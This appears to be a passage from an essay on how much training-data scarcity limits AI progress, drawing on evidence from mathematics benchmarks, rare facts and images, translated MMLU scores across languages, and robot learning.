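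Repeated attempts don't explain the rise either. In 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath problems 32 times. Together, these runs solved 46% of the problems, but only one that had not been solved in other runs of any model. ChatGPT Agent, the only system compared that had web search, solved 14 that no other model solved. Better tools therefore helped more than further attempts by the same model, but most of the later gains must have come from better models.

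Mathematicians did not write many times more research in those 14 months than they had before, so the amount of text on the subject did not determine the pace of improvement. It probably helped that programs can check many mathematical answers.

Even so, a perfect checker isn't enough. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the proof assistant Lean verifies every answer. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%). The near-perfect score on Tier 4 leaves little room for improvement on that test, but plenty of harder mathematics remains.

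### Rare facts and rare objects

The oldest evidence across subjects comes from tests of single facts. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted, for each of a set of trivia questions, how many documents in a model's training corpus mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

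Kandpal's team ran three checks that together give good evidence that models failed on rare facts because they had seen too little relevant text, rather than because the questions were harder. When the team removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions from a corpus and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on those questions fell. People who had Wikipedia pages in front of them did best on the questions with few relevant documents. When models were given a passage containing the answer, most of the disadvantage of rare facts disappeared.

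Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues did similar work with images in 2024. They took 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animals and vehicles, from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five collections of captioned images. Across 34 models that recognize or generate images, performance improved steadily only when the number of examples grew exponentially. The pattern remained when they controlled for how closely the test images resembled the training images.

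Rare objects could still be harder to tell apart, as two similar aircraft are. In 2025 Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie avoided this problem by studying rare combinations of objects. They measured how often two things appear together relative to how common each is separately. An image model's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images that scored lowest on this measure than on the 5% that scored highest. Difficulty is a poor explanation for that gap, because an ordinary object is in principle no harder to recognize next to something unexpected.

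In another follow-up from 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues searched inside two language models with public training data for a simple rule connecting, for example, countries with their capitals. Such a rule formed consistently once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in one model's training data and 2,000 times in the other's, regardless of when in training this happened.

How many facts a model learns seems to depend on its size as well as on how often the facts appear in its training text. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports results from June 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among models with public parameters, larger ones were clearly more accurate. Small and large models often train on similar corpora, so small models probably miss many facts that were in their training text, and what limits them there is their size.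 Fable 5 led the test with 40 points, seven more than the previous best, and most of that lead came from knowing more answers.

Web search or training on many rewrites of the same few articles can often make up for a fact's rarity, as long as somebody has written the fact down.

### The same questions in different languages

Translating the same questions into many languages keeps their difficulty the same while varying the amount of text available for learning each language. OpenAI paid professional translators to translate MMLU, the set of exam questions that Hoffmann's team used to test Chinchilla. OpenAI published these scores for GPT-5 in August 2025. The shares of Common Crawl are approximate.

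| Language | Share of Common Crawl | GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5% | 91.0% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | 89.2% |
| Swahili | 0.01% | 88.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.001% | 80.6% |

Spanish has about 500 times as much text as Swahili, but its score is only three points higher. To answer chemistry questions in Swahili, a model can evidently learn the chemistry mostly from English and needs only enough Swahili to understand the question. The drop at Yoruba suggests that below some amount of text, even understanding the question becomes difficult.

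The gap between Bengali and Yoruba has narrowed in percentage points. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 80% in Bengali and 62% in Yoruba, a gap of 18 points, compared with about 9 for GPT-5. But the number of mistakes fell by almost the same proportion in both languages, so GPT-5 still made nearly twice as many in Yoruba as in Bengali.

The gaps are larger with other models and harder questions. MMLU-ProX, which Weihao Xuan and colleagues published in 2025, has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Tests of 36 models found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with a lot of text and languages with little.

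Translating a question doesn't hold everything else equal. Developers have less reason to spend money on Yoruba than on Spanish, because fewer of their paying customers use Yoruba. Tokenizers also tend to split Yoruba into more pieces than Spanish, and a translation error can make a question unanswerable.

Testing models with translated questions also hides shortages of data on subjects that people discuss in only one language. In 2024 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28% of MMLU questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture, and that 85% of the geography questions requiring regional knowledge were about North America or Europe. A Yoruba translation of the test still includes questions about American law. To find out what a model lacks on subjects discussed only in Yoruba, or only in Chinese, researchers have to start with questions written in that language.

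### Robots

Robotics has far less data to learn from than language modeling does. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 95,000 years to get through Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar calculation in 2025 and called the difference between that reading time and the available robot recordings a "100,000-year data gap". One of the largest collections belongs to the company Generalist, which reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. An hour of robot video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale.

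A controlled experiment shows that more recordings do help. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues trained robot arms on varying numbers of recorded human demonstrations of the same tasks, such as pouring water, and tested the arms in new places and with new objects. Success improved steadily with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Because the task and the robot stayed the same, neither difficulty nor hardware can explain the improvement. Once each place had enough demonstrations, more made little difference. For two of the tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to reach a success rate of about 90%.

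Recent results from general models challenge the idea that robots must learn mainly from robot data. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026 on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-arm robot. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, and Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, scored 27.6%. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the other general models ran on the same harness and that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built for robots.

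If a model that learned mostly from text, code and images can control a robot arm, a shortage of robot recordings matters much less than it would seem from the 100,000-year figure. Anthropic claims that the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. But it may have trained the model on other robot tasks, real or simulated, and outsiders can't check whether it did. A jump from 28% to 65% in two months looks more like the result of deliberate effort than a side effect of general progress.

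Grippers in the simulator don't wear out or slip unexpectedly, so bad hardware doesn't explain Fable 5.1's failures. These idealized conditions also make the new score a weak guide to performance in real factories, where lighting changes and parts arrive dirty.

Systems built for robots have reached high success rates on narrow jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At one part every ten seconds, it would fail about 14 times an hour. A factory can collect data on the same job all day, so success there doesn't show how well the system would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

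### Scarce, hard, unprofitable or hard to check

Ranking subjects by how quickly machine learning has progressed in them can't show how much data matters, because the possible causes tend to occur together. Programming has a huge amount of public text, automatic tests, and customers willing to pay, so any of the three could explain its rapid progress. Household robots have little recorded experience, slow and expensive trials, and few buyers so far.

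Subjects that have one possible cause of progress but lack another are more useful to compare. There is little text about research mathematics and little direct revenue in it, but answers are often easy to check, and progress has been very fast. The web has billions of images and videos, but nobody can check automatically whether a client would accept an animation, and the best system completed under 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In this pair, ease of checking predicts progress better than the supply of data does, but it is only one pair, and the scores come from very different tests.

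Epoch AI's scores for separate subjects can't show whether AI has advanced further in one subject than in another, because Epoch AI scales each subject to the same level as its overall index. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, which means that Astra is unusually good at mathematics for a model of its general ability. Even the evidence that progress has sped up since 2024 relies heavily on subjects where answers are easy to check. Two of the four measures that Epoch AI used to test for a speed-up are METR's software tasks and an index of mathematics scores.

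A fair comparison changes one cause and holds the others constant. In Kandpal's retraining experiment and Lin's robot demonstrations, only the amount of data changed. Translating the same questions into different languages tests the effect of how much text each language has, but developers also spend different amounts on each language. To separate the two effects, one could compare languages where more text doesn't coincide with more potential customers. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 native speakers but far more text on the web than Yoruba, which has tens of millions. If models do better in Icelandic, the number of potential customers is unlikely to be the reason, although Iceland's wealth could also attract developers' attention.

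A fully open model such as Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test. Researchers could remove 90% of the documents on a subject where a program can check answers, such as geometry, and on one where it can't, such as art history, and retrain the model. They could then give the original and retrained models the same training with rewards. If the retrained model caught up in geometry but not in art history, practice would have replaced the missing text only where answers can be checked automatically. If it stayed behind in both, the text would have supplied something that practice could not.
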